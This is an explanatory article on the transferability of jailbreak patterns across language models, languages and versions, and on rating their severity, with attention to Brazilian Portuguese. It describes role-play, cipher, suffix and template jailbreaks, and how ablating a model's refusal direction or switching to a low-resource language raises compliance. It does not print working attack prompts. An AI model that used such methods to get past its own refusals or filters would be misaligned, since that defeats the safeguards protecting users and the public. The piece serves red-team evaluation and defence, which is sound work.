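# Transferability of adversarial prompt patterns across language models and languages, and its place in severity ratings

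## What it means for an attack pattern to transfer

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse certain requests, such as help with fraud or malicious software. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model into answering a request its developer wanted it to refuse. Many jailbreaks have a reusable form, called the attack pattern, that stays the same while the harmful task or question inside it, called the request, changes. A pattern transfers when it still works after something around it has changed, usually the model or the language.

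*SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), formally separates the pattern from the request. An attacker starts with a request P that the model would normally refuse, applies a transformation T to it, and sends the model T(P). The jailbreak succeeds if the model's answer fulfills P. The pattern is T, and studying transfer means finding out where else the same T works.

In a typical finding, a tester reports that a role-play pattern, used in English on one model (Model A), obtained usable answers to 40 of 50 requests for help with payment fraud. Someone then has to decide how serious this is and whether engineers should drop other work to fix it, without knowing whether the pattern works on other vendors' models, in Portuguese, or for requests unrelated to payments. They also don't know whether it will still work next month, when the vendor replaces Model A with a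 new version.

### Models, languages, requests and versions

Each of those questions concerns a different kind of generalisation, and a yes to one is not a yes to the others.

Cross-model transfer means that a pattern a tester found on one model, the source model, also works on target models for which nobody adapted it. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) uses "transferability" in this sense and includes targets whose architecture or training data differ from the source's. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) reported in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that prompts found on open models also worked on the public versions of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. However, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) write in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* that jailbreaks transfer only sometimes, and that the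 field had no principled way to predict when they would.

Cross-language transfer means that the pattern still works after someone translates it into another language, and the model may well be the same. Breadth across requests is the number of kinds of request for which the pattern works on a single model. Transfer to a new version is close to cross-model transfer, since a new version is technically another model, but it should be assessed separately because the vendor may have trained the new version against this pattern. Xu and colleagues warn that an attack may stop working on newer versions even within one model family. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing v0.5 of the Jailbreak Benchmark from MLCommons*, ask organisations to retest after every model update.

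The literature often blurs the differences between an attack's spread across models, requests and languages, mostly because its terms are inconsistent. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), a "universal" attack is one that works on arbitrary inputs, while "transfer" means working across models. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, likewise uses "universality" for the number of distinct offensive tasks a technique works on, but also calls this "breadth". In the *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* of the bug-bounty company 0DIN, "breadth" is instead the spread over models and vendors, and "retargetability" is the spread over subjects. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, uses "transfer" for languages too. Readers therefore need to check whether a pattern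 described as "broad" worked across many models or many questions.

Two invented patterns illustrate how much the kinds of transfer can differ. The first is the role-play pattern from the finding above, and the second is an encoding pattern, which disguises the text of the request.

| Setting (all figures invented) | Role-play pattern | Encoding pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, English, payment fraud | 80% | 80% |
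| Model B (another vendor), English, payment fraud | 60% | 2% |
| Model A, Brazilian Portuguese, payment fraud | 70% | 6% |
| Model A, English, ten other subjects | 4% | 76% |
| Next version of Model A, English, payment fraud | 10% | 78% |

The role-play pattern seems to transfer to another vendor's model and to Portuguese, but it works for few harmful requests besides fraud, and one update nearly eliminates its effect. The encoding pattern works only on Model A and in English, but there it works for almost every type of harmful request and survives the update. Model A's vendor therefore has more to fear from the encoding pattern, while a Brazilian bank that runs several vendors' models might worry more about role-play, at least until the next version is released.

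### Exact text, translation, idea

Testing "the same pattern" in a new setting can mean reusing the exact text, translating it, or rewording the underlying idea to suit that setting. Success supports a different claim in each case.

If the exact text works on Model B, anyone who finds it can use it there by copying and pasting. But this is only weak evidence about the flaw itself, because the success may depend on details of that one string. Failure is harder to interpret, since models differ in the input format they expect. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, tried intermediate versions of a small Brazilian model with chat formats it had never learned, and the model completely lost track of what it was asked. For example, it answered a question about photosynthesis by describing a photograph. An attack sent to such a model in the wrong format could easily fail regardless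 of how good its safeguards are.

Translating an attack is the closest equivalent to reusing its exact text in another language. If an English pattern still works when translated into Portuguese, a person with a machine translator can reuse it against Portuguese-language services. If it fails, either the safeguards worked in Portuguese or the translation damaged the pattern, and the failure alone does not show which. The Frontier Model Forum warns of such damage in benchmarks, where translation from English introduces unnatural phrasing and changes in meaning.

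The underlying idea is the loosest of the three. MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, observed in 2026 that a single attack mechanism can take many surface forms, and concluded that a benchmark needs several variants of each mechanism, chosen by documented rules. Unlike translation, rewording could also move a scenario from an American institution to a Brazilian one. Success with a reworded idea suggests that the two settings share a weakness, and that blocking one particular wording will not fix it. But the more the tester changes, the less the success can be attributed to the original pattern. A tester who rewrites after every refusal until Model B complies has learned something useful, that Model B is vulnerable to some role-play pattern, but has not shown that the original pattern transfers.

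### Refusals, filters and success rates

The defenses an attack pattern has to get past differ between products. In safety training, the developer teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Filters are separate programs, often AI classifiers, that inspect the prompt before the model receives it or the answer before the user does. Anthropic runs such classifiers alongside its model Claude Fable 5, in addition to safety training, controls on who gets access, and later monitoring of use.

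A pattern may defeat a model's safety training and still be blocked by a filter, so an attack that fails on another vendor's product does not show that the underlying model would have refused. The Frontier Model Forum says it is not yet clear whether weaker safety outside English comes from the model, the filters, or both, and it wants evaluators to test the model and the finished product separately. Outsiders often cannot do this. In *Além da Distância Linguística* (2026), Silva and Westphall tested Sabiá-3, a Brazilian model that outsiders can access only through its maker's online interface. They logged the provider's blocks separately from the model's refusals, but could not rule out moderation they could not see.

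The usual measure of a pattern's success is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts in which the model gives a harmful and usable answer:

ASR = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

Silva and Westphall count an attack as a failure if it produces no usable answer, meaning that the model refuses, answers irrelevantly or gives an answer of no harmful use. They leave technical faults out of the denominator of the attack success rate (ASR). A judge, either a person or another model, decides whether an attack succeeded. Under Xu and colleagues' definition of a successful jailbreak, the judge compares the answer with the original request rather than the prompt actually sent, because the pattern may have changed the wording too much for the intent to show. The rate also depends on the judge. Ferreira and Hayashi, in *Diferenciação de Ataques em Português e em Inglês*, found that an automated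 judge missed four times more jailbreaks in Portuguese than in English, enough to make a Portuguese ASR falsely reassuring.

Even so, ASR is still the dominant measure in the field. Xu and colleagues compared 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys, and counted 20 that judge attacks by ASR alone and only three that cover transferability. Their remedy includes a transfer ratio, which is the ASR on the target divided by the ASR on the source. For the role-play pattern on Model B, the ratio is 0.60 ÷ 0.80 = 0.75, which looks like solid transfer.

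The pattern's 60% success rate on Model B may not show that it transferred. Suppose that Model B answers 56% of the same fraud requests when someone asks directly, without the pattern. Against this direct-request baseline, the role-play pattern added only 4 percentage points. On Model A, where the baseline was 4%, it added 76. Model B has a serious problem, but the pattern is hardly the cause, and a repair aimed at the pattern would leave the problem in place.

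Goel and colleagues build this comparison into their benchmark. Their "Resilience Gap" is the share of safe answers to plain prompts minus the share of safe answers under attack. If every answer counts as either safe or a success for the attack, the gap equals the ASR minus the baseline, which is 76 points for Model A (96 − 20) and 4 for Model B (44 − 40). An assessor who looks only at the transfer ratio would list Model B among the models the pattern affects. Subtracting the baseline shows that the pattern adds little there, and that Model B's failures on plain prompts call for a separate and probably more urgent report.

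### Severity, likelihood and priority

Ranking a finding requires separating severity, likelihood and priority, which people often confuse. Severity is how bad the consequences are if someone uses the flaw. Likelihood is the chance that someone will. Priority is the finding's place in the repair queue, which depends on both and on other factors such as the cost of the fix. A severe flaw in a product that the company is about to withdraw may rightly wait behind a moderate one in a product that is staying. Transfer complicates the ranking because it affects all three. A pattern that works across vendors exposes more systems to harm, gives more people a reason to share it, and may need several companies to act together.

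Software security has an established tool for rating severity, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The US National Vulnerability Database's *Vulnerability Metrics* explains that an assessor rates a flaw on a set of metrics, which produce a score from 0 to 10. In the current version, 4.0, scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 to 10 Critical. Base metrics describe the flaw's innate characteristics, Threat metrics cover what changes over time through outside events, and Environmental metrics cover what the flaw means for a particular organisation. The database assesses only the Base metrics. *Vulnerability Metrics* states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk" and treats the score as one factor in deciding what to fix first.

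Jailbreaks fit this scheme badly, partly because a software flaw usually affects named versions of a named product, while a jailbreak succeeds at some rate on a set of models and languages that nobody has fully tested. The National Vulnerability Database assumes the worst when information is missing, so a published flaw with no details scores 10. Applied to jailbreaks, the same rule would treat every untested model and language as affected, and many findings from English-only tests would be ranked near the top. Scales made for jailbreaks, including 0DIN's JEF and Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS), differ in how much weight they give transfer.

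### Why Brazilian Portuguese

Nearly all of Brazil's more than 200 million inhabitants speak Portuguese, which makes it an important test of whether attack patterns transfer. According to the Frontier Model Forum, safety training weakens most in languages with little digital text, and a developer could regard those languages as marginal. If patterns found in English work better in Portuguese, however, the weakness affects a very large number of ordinary users.

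Published safety testing in languages other than English is thin. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 count in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were only in English. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) reports that Yong and colleagues surveyed nearly 300 publications and found that even well-resourced languages other than English receive minimal attention. AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark, covers English, French and Chinese, and the Frontier Model Forum lists five Asian languages as planned additions.

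Silva, Gomes and Branco (2026), in *CLARIN-PT-LDB*, knew of no benchmark that tested a model's safeguards in any variety of Portuguese. They made one for European Portuguese by translating 939 English requests and correcting the translations by hand. Brazilian Portuguese already had a public leaderboard with nine benchmarks covering school and bar exams, sentence comparison, hate-speech detection and sentiment, but none tests whether a model refuses requests. Bunn, Sá and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Small Language Models in Portuguese under Red Teaming*, call the safety of small models under reworded prompts "underexplored" for Brazilian Portuguese.

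The other reason to choose Brazil is that it has its own models. Maritaca AI makes the Sabiá series, and there are smaller open families such as Tucano and Manacá. Their developers have published more about what the models can do than about what they refuse. In *Sabiá-4 Technical Report*, Laitz, Almeida and colleagues (2026) evaluate the newest Sabiá models in six categories, including Brazilian legislation and tool use but not safety. Menezes and colleagues criticize developers, including themselves, for rarely documenting safety work on Brazilian models as carefully as the original training. They tested their first Manacá chat model for safety on 16 items, too few for a meaningful statistical comparison, and their second on 218.

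With local models available, a tester can vary model and language independently. If a pattern found in English on an American model fails in Portuguese on a Brazilian one, either change could be the cause. The tester can begin to separate the two effects by trying the pattern in Portuguese on the American model and in English on the Brazilian one.

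## Why a pattern works on a model it was not written for

Assessors can't test a pattern on every model, so they often have to judge how likely it is to work on an untested one. That depends on why it worked elsewhere. If a role-play pattern works on Models A and B because both were trained on the same web pages, Model C probably shares the weakness. But if it works on B only because B is a modified copy of A, the second success is little evidence about Model C.

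Researchers have proposed four reasons why a pattern transfers between models: their training data overlaps, their refusal training is similar, one model is derived from the other, or their internal representations (the numbers a model computes while it processes text) are similar. These causes are hard to separate because two models with the same training data often develop similar representations.

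### Shared data and shared gaps

Vendors train their models on large parts of the same public internet. If this shared data causes transfer, patterns written in ordinary language should carry over between vendors, because all the models were trained on similar fiction, manuals and arguments. Machine-generated strings of meaningless characters should carry over less. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) found that, on older models, readable prompts that had worked on Vicuna, an open model, transferred better than machine-generated strings to every target except GPT-3.5. The proposed explanation is that readable prompts exploit weaknesses common to models with similar training data. The result fits this explanation but cannot confirm it, because the experiment did not vary the training data.

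Models from different vendors also make similar mistakes outside safety. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and finds that their errors correlate at 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Suggested causes include overlapping data, similar training on human preferences and similar architecture. This is indirect support at best, because some of the answers may have leaked into the training data and a bad forecast is a different failure from a harmful answer.

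Refusal training could produce shared weaknesses of its own. Xu and colleagues observe that most safety training datasets consist mainly of short, single question-and-answer exchanges. If several vendors train on few long conversations, patterns that unfold over a long conversation should work on many of their models. A vendor that adds such conversations to its training data should then become less vulnerable to these patterns, while the other vendors' models remain as vulnerable as before.

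If one model has been better trained to refuse than another, attacks should also transfer more easily in one direction than the other. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, found that nonsense strings developed on a small Llama 3.2 model worked on a Qwen 2.5 model much more often than the reverse. They consider the Llama model better aligned. Xu and colleagues likewise warn that attacks developed on advanced models endanger weaker ones. A successful attack on a well-defended model is therefore a stronger reason to worry about a poorly defended one than the other way round.

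### Common descent and common vendor

Many companies build their model by fine-tuning one that another developer has released, which means training it further for their own purpose. The new model keeps much of what the old one learned, so it probably keeps many of its weaknesses too. *One Leak Away* (2025) used the internal activity of one Llama 2 model to predict whether a jailbreak would work on models fine-tuned from it. It reports about 75% accuracy on fine-tuned models that were not used to build the predictor.

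*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The rate was 97% for a Llama 3.2 model that handles images and the related Llama 3.1 text model. Across several collections of models, the largest with 349, pairs agreed more often if they had the same developer, the same architecture or a similar size. More accurate models also agreed more, so progress may be making different vendors' mistakes more alike.

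Coming from the same provider is a weaker reason to expect transfer between two models than being built from the same base model. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, collected answers from 82 models by 24 providers and measured how similar the models' answers were. They then applied defenses tuned for one model to others. A defense from the model with the most similar answers cut attack success by 32.7 percentage points on average, compared with 28.6 for a defense from another model by the same provider. The difference shrank to 0.9 points when an AI judge replaced a simple search for refusal phrases.

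Helm and colleagues found that, by the simpler judge, a defense from a model by the same provider did no better than one from a randomly chosen model. They were transferring defenses rather than attack patterns, but the result is a reason not to assume that models from the same provider are closely related, since they may have little in common. Different companies may also sell versions of the same model.

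### Similar internals or similar behavior

Angell, Brinkmann and He looked for a more general cause in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025). They tested 33 attacks on 20 open Llama, Gemma and Qwen models from 2024, which makes 380 ordered pairs of source and target. Attacks were more likely to transfer when they worked strongly on the source model and when the two models had similar representations of harmless prompts.

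This correlation could still come from shared data or shared refusal training. To test whether similarity itself matters, Angell and colleagues made pairs of models more alike through distillation, which trains one model (the student) on the answers of another (the teacher). They trained the student only on the teacher's answers to harmless requests and on the student's own earlier refusals, so that it would keep its safeguards. In one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In the other two it rose by 0.10 to 0.12, which is substantial given that few pairs in the main study exceeded 0.5. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that worked on the student were then more likely to work on the teacher.

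The student was not trained on the teacher's refusals, so copied refusal training is an unlikely explanation. But the experiment covers only three pairs, each with one training setup, and every model in the study is text-only and has the same broad architecture. The first abstract of *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* used the word "causally" to describe how greater similarity increases transfer, but the conference version uses "systematically".

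*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* offers a rival account, in which similar behavior is enough. The argument starts from a simplified model that computes

f(x) = w · φ(x)

where φ turns the text x into internal numbers and w turns those numbers into an output. A second model scrambles the internal numbers with an invertible matrix Q, so that they become Q⁻¹φ(x), and compensates by using Qᵀw in place of w. The two scramblings cancel out, and both models give the same output for every text. Any text that defeats the first model must therefore defeat the second, however different their internals are.

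If an attacker could instead add some δ directly to the internal numbers, the first model's output would shift by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ, which are usually unequal. Experiments on eight language models agreed with this, since attacks that altered the numbers fed into the model instead of the text almost never carried over.

The distillation experiment cannot settle the dispute, because training a student model on a teacher's answers makes it both behave and represent text more like the teacher. A later abstract of the rival paper, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, is closer to Angell and colleagues' view and describes the alignment of models' internal geometries as "the deciding mechanism".

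For someone assessing a commercial product, the disagreement matters less than it may seem, because outsiders can observe only the model's behavior. Helm and colleagues also used only behavior. With a model's responses to 10 prompts and stored responses from other models, they could identify the most vulnerable quarter of models with a score of 0.84, where 1 is perfect. With 50 prompts, the score was 0.94. Harmless prompts were about as informative as a typical category of harmful ones. The method estimates how vulnerable a model is overall, not whether a particular pattern will work on it.

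### One refusal mechanism, many languages

The reason to expect transfer between languages comes from experiments that locate refusal inside a model. Researchers record the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts, average each set, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. The result is called the refusal direction. Removing activity along this direction makes the model answer harmful requests, while adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

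At least some text attacks work through this mechanism. Ball and colleagues generated 10,000 nonsense strings for each of four open models. In all four, strings that pushed the model's activity further from the refusal direction were more likely to work on other requests. The similarity in meaning between two requests explained less than 5% of the variation in success.

For role-play, the pattern's meaning seems to matter more than its wording. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports that ten rewordings of the same persona shifted a Llama 2 model's activity along the refusal direction by similar amounts, while the shift varied between personas. A good translation also changes the words but keeps the meaning, so it might preserve the effect, although the rewordings were tested on only one old model family.

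Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless prompts from English into 13 other languages. When they computed the refusal direction from English prompts and removed it, the models complied with far more harmful requests in every language. Removing a direction computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts had nearly the same effect, with compliance near or above 90% in the other languages that had working safeguards. The models seem to use one refusal mechanism for many languages.

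Yet the same models refused harmful requests at very different rates across languages. Before any intervention, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of plain harmful requests in English, 2.4% in Spanish, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba.

Both findings can hold because refusing takes two steps, recognizing that a request is harmful and then declining it. The second step is largely shared between languages, but recognition is weaker in some languages than in others. Wang and colleagues found that harmful and harmless prompts produced clearly separate clusters of internal activity in English, but that the clusters overlapped more in other languages. The harmful prompts that the model complied with lay between the two clusters. On a standard measure of separation, Llama 3.1 scored 0.50 for English and 0.22 for German. The measure is imperfect, since Yoruba scored higher than German, at 0.32, even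 though the model complied far more often in Yoruba.

A pattern that suppresses refusal in English should often do so in translation, because the model's mechanism for declining is shared across languages. Some requests will also succeed in the other language without any pattern because the model is weak at recognizing them there, which raises the direct-request baseline.

A replication on one model, Qwen2.5-14B, shows where the first prediction fails. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added three languages with little digital text. The model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Removing the English refusal direction raised compliance in Belarusian to more than 99%. But removing the direction computed from Bashkir prompts had almost no effect on English and did not raise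 compliance even in Bashkir.

After Ivanova removed the Tajik direction, the model complied with 92% of Tajik requests, the same share as before. To allow for such high baselines, she calculated how much of the remaining room each intervention used:

Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) ÷ (1 − compliance before)

For Tajik on Tajik this is zero. For the English direction on Bashkir, compliance rose from 87.9% to 97.7%, so Δ is 0.098 ÷ 0.121, or about 0.81. The rise was small in absolute terms, but it was most of the increase possible. Strengthening refusal was harder. Adding the English direction cut compliance to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. Ivanova used machine translations and checked them using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, so poor translation may explain some of the weakness in Bashkir.

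Neither study included Portuguese. Spanish and Italian, its closest relatives in Wang and colleagues' set, had compliance rates close to the English rate in all three models compared, so Brazilian Portuguese probably behaves more like English than like Tajik. An assessor has good reason to expect many English patterns to work in Portuguese too. But the researchers edited the models' internals and did not translate attack patterns, so only tests with actual prompts can confirm that the patterns transfer.

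### Why transfer fails

A target can share the source's weakness and still resist the attack, most obviously because a separate filter blocks it. Helm and colleagues counted providers' blocks and empty answers as refusals, so their success rates partly reflect products rather than models. Angell and colleagues recommend filters because they are outside the model. If similar representations cause transfer, more refusal training may not remove the shared weakness, but a vendor can inspect and update a filter separately.

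A pattern may also fail because the target model is too weak to follow it. An encoding pattern, for example, works only if the model can decode the request. Angell and colleagues found that persona-style patterns transfer far more often than ciphers, which they attribute to ciphers exploiting quirks of individual models. But several of their models had 2 billion parameters or fewer and may have been unable to decode the text.

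Ciphers are common in attacks on stronger models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) assembles 28 jailbreaks, most from experienced testers who attacked deployed safeguards, and 19 of the 28 use ciphers. As more models learn to decode ciphers well, cipher patterns may transfer more often than they did between 2024 models.

Other patterns depend on details that the target lacks. Before a model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into pieces, usually words or parts of words, and different vendors' tokenizers split the same text differently. A nonsense string tuned to the way one model's tokenizer splits text may lose its effect on another model. A literal translation can also lose wordplay that relies on an English word's spelling or double meaning.

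The same model can respond differently in two products because companies add their own standing instructions, called a system prompt. Helm and colleagues gave one small Gemma model 100 different system prompts, and its ASR ranged from 22% to 80%. A model's answers to the same prompt also vary by chance. When Angell and colleagues collected ten answers to each prompt, nearly one prompt in five received both the lowest and the highest possible score. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that a pattern does not transfer.

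### Two models of one family

Suppose a report states that a role-play pattern works on four models, and all four are versions of the same open model. This looks like four confirmations but is closer to one. Statisticians have a simple correction for such overlap. If every pair among n results has correlation ρ, together they carry about as much information as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent results. With an invented correlation of 0.9 between the four relatives, their successes count as 4 ÷ 3.7, or about 1.1. If the four models came from unrelated developers and the correlation were 0.3, they would count as 4 ÷ 1.9, or about 2.1. Even then they would not amount to four, because unrelated developers still use much of the same data.

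Results from two models of one family are therefore not independent evidence that a pattern works across vendors. But if a pattern works on two sizes of a model, a third size is probably vulnerable too. A tester learns more about whether the weakness extends beyond the family by testing one unrelated model than by testing several more from the same family.

Assessors should group models by descent rather than by brand where they can. If a Brazilian company's chatbot is a fine-tuned version of an American open model, the two belong in the same group. Vendors do not always disclose what they built a model from or whose outputs they trained it on. If descent is unknown, unusually similar answers to the same harmless prompts are a reason to count two models as one until there is better information.

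## Testing one pattern on several models

A cross-model test should show whether a pattern that worked on one model also works on another when only the model changes. Pasting the same prompt into several chatbots rarely shows this, because the products differ in their filters and settings, and some models answer harmful requests without any attack. A tester who rewords the pattern before recording how the original performed also can't tell whether it transferred.

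### Before the first attempt

The tester first freezes the pattern by saving everything the target will receive apart from the request itself, including the exact wording, any system prompt and any follow-up messages. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), written for the research nonprofit FAR.AI, compares several vendors' safeguards and distinguishes static from dynamic attacks. In a static attack, nobody changes the prompts in response to the target's answers, though the attack may include a fixed follow-up message or a rewrite by another model that never sees those answers. Only a static attack counts as frozen. If the target expects a different input format, the tester should make that change beforehand and record it.

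Testers who already know a model can also adapt a pattern to it without meaning to. Scale Labs, which has run a leaderboard of human attacks on models, warned that its testers might write prompts that suit the known weaknesses of models they were familiar with. It had them practise on three other companies' models, which it chose partly because it thought they were less likely to have been distilled from a model on the leaderboard.

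The tester should choose the requests before seeing any results and use the same ones on every model. Some should be unpublished, since a developer may have trained its model on the public ones. Xu and colleagues measured this effect by training two older models on HarmBench, a public set of 200 harmful requests. The average ASR of 13 attacks fell by about 28 percentage points on those requests and by 26 points on new ones, so most of the drop came from the models becoming more cautious in general, not from memorizing the benchmark.

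The target should also recognize the requests as harmful, because otherwise its answers show a gap in its policy and are weak evidence about the pattern. Timm and colleagues asked each model to label their 360 requests as harmful or harmless, and counted a blocked attempt as "harmful". Grok 4.5 labelled 359 of them harmful but still answered 15 when asked plainly up to ten times.

The tester should prioritise covering different model families over different brands, since related models tend to fail together. A sensible set includes one close relative of the source model, to check whether the family shares the weakness, and models from as many unrelated families as the budget allows. A model's capability is a poor predictor of its resistance. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing at the UK AI Security Institute, reported that capability explained only about 10% of the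 variation.

For each model, the tester then records the exact version, date, interface and settings. Settings include the temperature, which controls how random the word choice is, and the reasoning level, which controls how long the model reasons before answering. Timm and colleagues ran most models at or near their highest reasoning level because they expect longer reasoning to make jailbreaks harder.

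Testers should record requests blocked by a filter before generation separately from requests refused by the model. When Timm and colleagues sent their requests plainly, Claude Fable 5's interface blocked every one before the model generated anything. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share blocked depended on the subject. In one half of the request set, it was 0% for chemical weapons, 94% for cyberattacks and 100% for biological weapons. Testers should also repeat some blocked requests, because a filter may block a request on one run and let it through on the next.

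### Running the baseline and the pattern

The tester now sends every request to every target without the pattern. The resulting compliance rates, or baselines, can differ widely between models. According to 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, the evaluation company Arena gave 15 open models 735 harmful requests drawn from real conversations and let them act on the requests in an isolated test environment. The most cautious model complied in 3.6% of runs and the least cautious in 44.2%. Without baselines, a pattern with no effect would appear to work far better on the least cautious model.

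A tester must fix the number of attempts per request in advance and use the same number with and without the pattern. Arena ran each request five times. On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs, but they complied at least once in five tries for 28.8% of requests. Both are legitimate success rates, so a tester who picks between them after seeing the results can nearly double the apparent danger.

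Repeated attempts are also worth less than they seem. For the least cautious model, the share of requests that succeeded at least once was 68.3%. If each run had been an independent draw at 44.2%, five tries would have produced a success for

1 − (1 − 0.442)⁵ ≈ 95%

of requests. The actual figure is much lower because the model kept complying with some requests and kept refusing others. A few repeats are enough to reveal chance variation, and after that a new request adds more information than another run of an old one.

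The tester now runs the frozen pattern. Sometimes this run is enough to show that the pattern transfers. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak developed for the predecessor of DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked unchanged on the new model.

If the frozen pattern fails, the tester may adapt it, but should log every change, the number of attempts and the time spent, and report the adapted result separately. Enough effort defeats almost any model, so an adapted result means little unless the log shows how much work it took. Davies reported that testers had broken every system they tried, while the time needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months.

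### Measuring transfer

Besides the ASR on each target, two measures cover most needs:

Conditional success = requests that succeed on both models ÷ requests that succeed on the source

Gain over baseline = ASR on the target − direct-request baseline on the target

Suppose a pattern found on Model D succeeds on 80 of 100 requests. The tester runs the same prompts on Model E, and 48 of those 80 succeed, so conditional success is 60%. The tester then gives Model E the same 80 requests without the pattern, and it answers 40 of them. The baseline is 50%, so the pattern adds only 10 percentage points, and a report that gave only the 60% figure could overstate how well the pattern transfers.

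The baseline must be measured on the same 80 requests, because requests that succeeded on the source model are probably easier than average. Using a baseline from all 100 could make the gain look larger than it is.

Since each request runs both ways, the tester can also see which answers changed. Suppose that with the pattern, Model E answers 12 of the 40 requests it refused when asked plainly, but refuses 4 of the 40 it had answered, perhaps because the odd wording looked suspicious. The pattern unlocked 30% of the refused requests, which is more informative than either the 60% answer rate or the 10-point rise. Even this result is uncertain, because if the pattern had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4, in either direction, would still occur about 8% of the time.

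The 20 requests that failed on Model D should also go to Model E. If 6 of them succeed, the ASR on Model E is 54 out of 100. The transfer ratio (the target's ASR divided by the source's) is then 0.54 ÷ 0.80, or about 0.68, while conditional success is still 0.60. The two measures are equal only if the target never complies with a request that failed on the source.

If testers take a pattern from each of several models and try it on all of them, the results fit in a source-by-target matrix. The figures here are invented and assume that every test uses the same 100 requests.

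| Pattern found on | ASR on Model D | ASR on Model E | ASR on Model F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model D | 80% | 54% | 12% |
| Model E | 31% | 76% | 5% |
| Model F | 66% | 71% | 58% |
| No pattern (baseline) | 4% | 44% | 2% |

Every pattern does well on Model E, but plain requests do too, which means that much of that column reflects the model's weak defenses. Model D's pattern has an ASR of 54% on Model E and 12% on Model F, but on both models that is 10 points more than plain requests achieve. The ASR is useful for deciding which product is exposed, and the gain over plain requests for deciding whether the pattern is responsible. Model F's pattern is the most worrying of the three because it works on the best-defended model and adds at least 27 points on each of the others.

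### How little a few vendors prove

Testers often summarize such a matrix by counting vendors, for example "works on three of five". The count says less than it seems to about vendors nobody tested. A common way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, which gives a plausible range for the true share when the sample is small. For an observed share p among n results, its limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

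where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.6 and n = 5, the range runs from about 23% to 88%. Three successes in five are therefore compatible with a pattern that works on a quarter of vendors and with one that works on nearly all of them. Even five out of five leaves a lower limit of about 57%.

A thousand requests per vendor would measure each vendor's attack success rate precisely, but the sample would still be only five vendors. The interval also assumes that they are a random sample of independent cases. In practice, testers choose the best-known products, and some of these may be related, so the real uncertainty is greater. A report should name the vendors and give the results for each instead of extrapolating to "most models".

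The same formula is more useful for a single target. For the 48 successes in 80 on Model E, the interval runs from 49% to 70%. This range estimates the pattern's success rate on similar requests to that model at that time.

### The Security Cube

Xu and colleagues' framework for comparing attacks, which they call the Security Cube, includes the transfer ratio and two other measures of transfer. Cross-model transferability is the ASR on the target of prompts written for the source. The Concentration Index per Attack (CIPA) describes how evenly an attack's success is spread over N models. It borrows from a formula that economists use to measure whether a few firms dominate a market:

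CIPA = Σ (αᵢ ÷ Σα)²

Here αᵢ is the ASR on model i, and Σα is the sum of the ASRs on all models. CIPA ranges from 1, for an attack that works on only one model, down to 1/N, for an attack that works equally well on all N models. Xu and colleagues used ten models, so the lowest possible value in their tests is 0.10.

They ran 13 attacks on those ten models, which date from 2023 to 2025. In a separate experiment, they wrote prompts on four source models and tried them on three others. The table shows six of the 13 attacks by class.

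| Class of attack | Average ASR when run afresh on each of ten models | CIPA | Average ASR of prompts moved to a new model | Average transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided by output probabilities | 58% | 0.16 | 43% | 0.46 |
| Persuasion | 49% | 0.12 | 36% | 0.90 |
| Multi-turn conversation | 61% | 0.11 | 31% | 0.62 |
| Decomposition | 26% | 0.15 | 11% | 2.62 |
| Mutated templates | 52% | 0.14 | 8% | 0.31 |
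| Cipher | 27% | 0.16 | 4% | 0.14 |

The template attack succeeded 52% of the time when it searched for a suitable prompt on each model, but its prompts succeeded only 8% of the time when moved to other models. Some of that drop may come from the different target models. Rerunning the whole search on each target measures how widely the method works, not whether a particular pattern transfers. The CIPA values come from these fresh runs, so they also describe methods.

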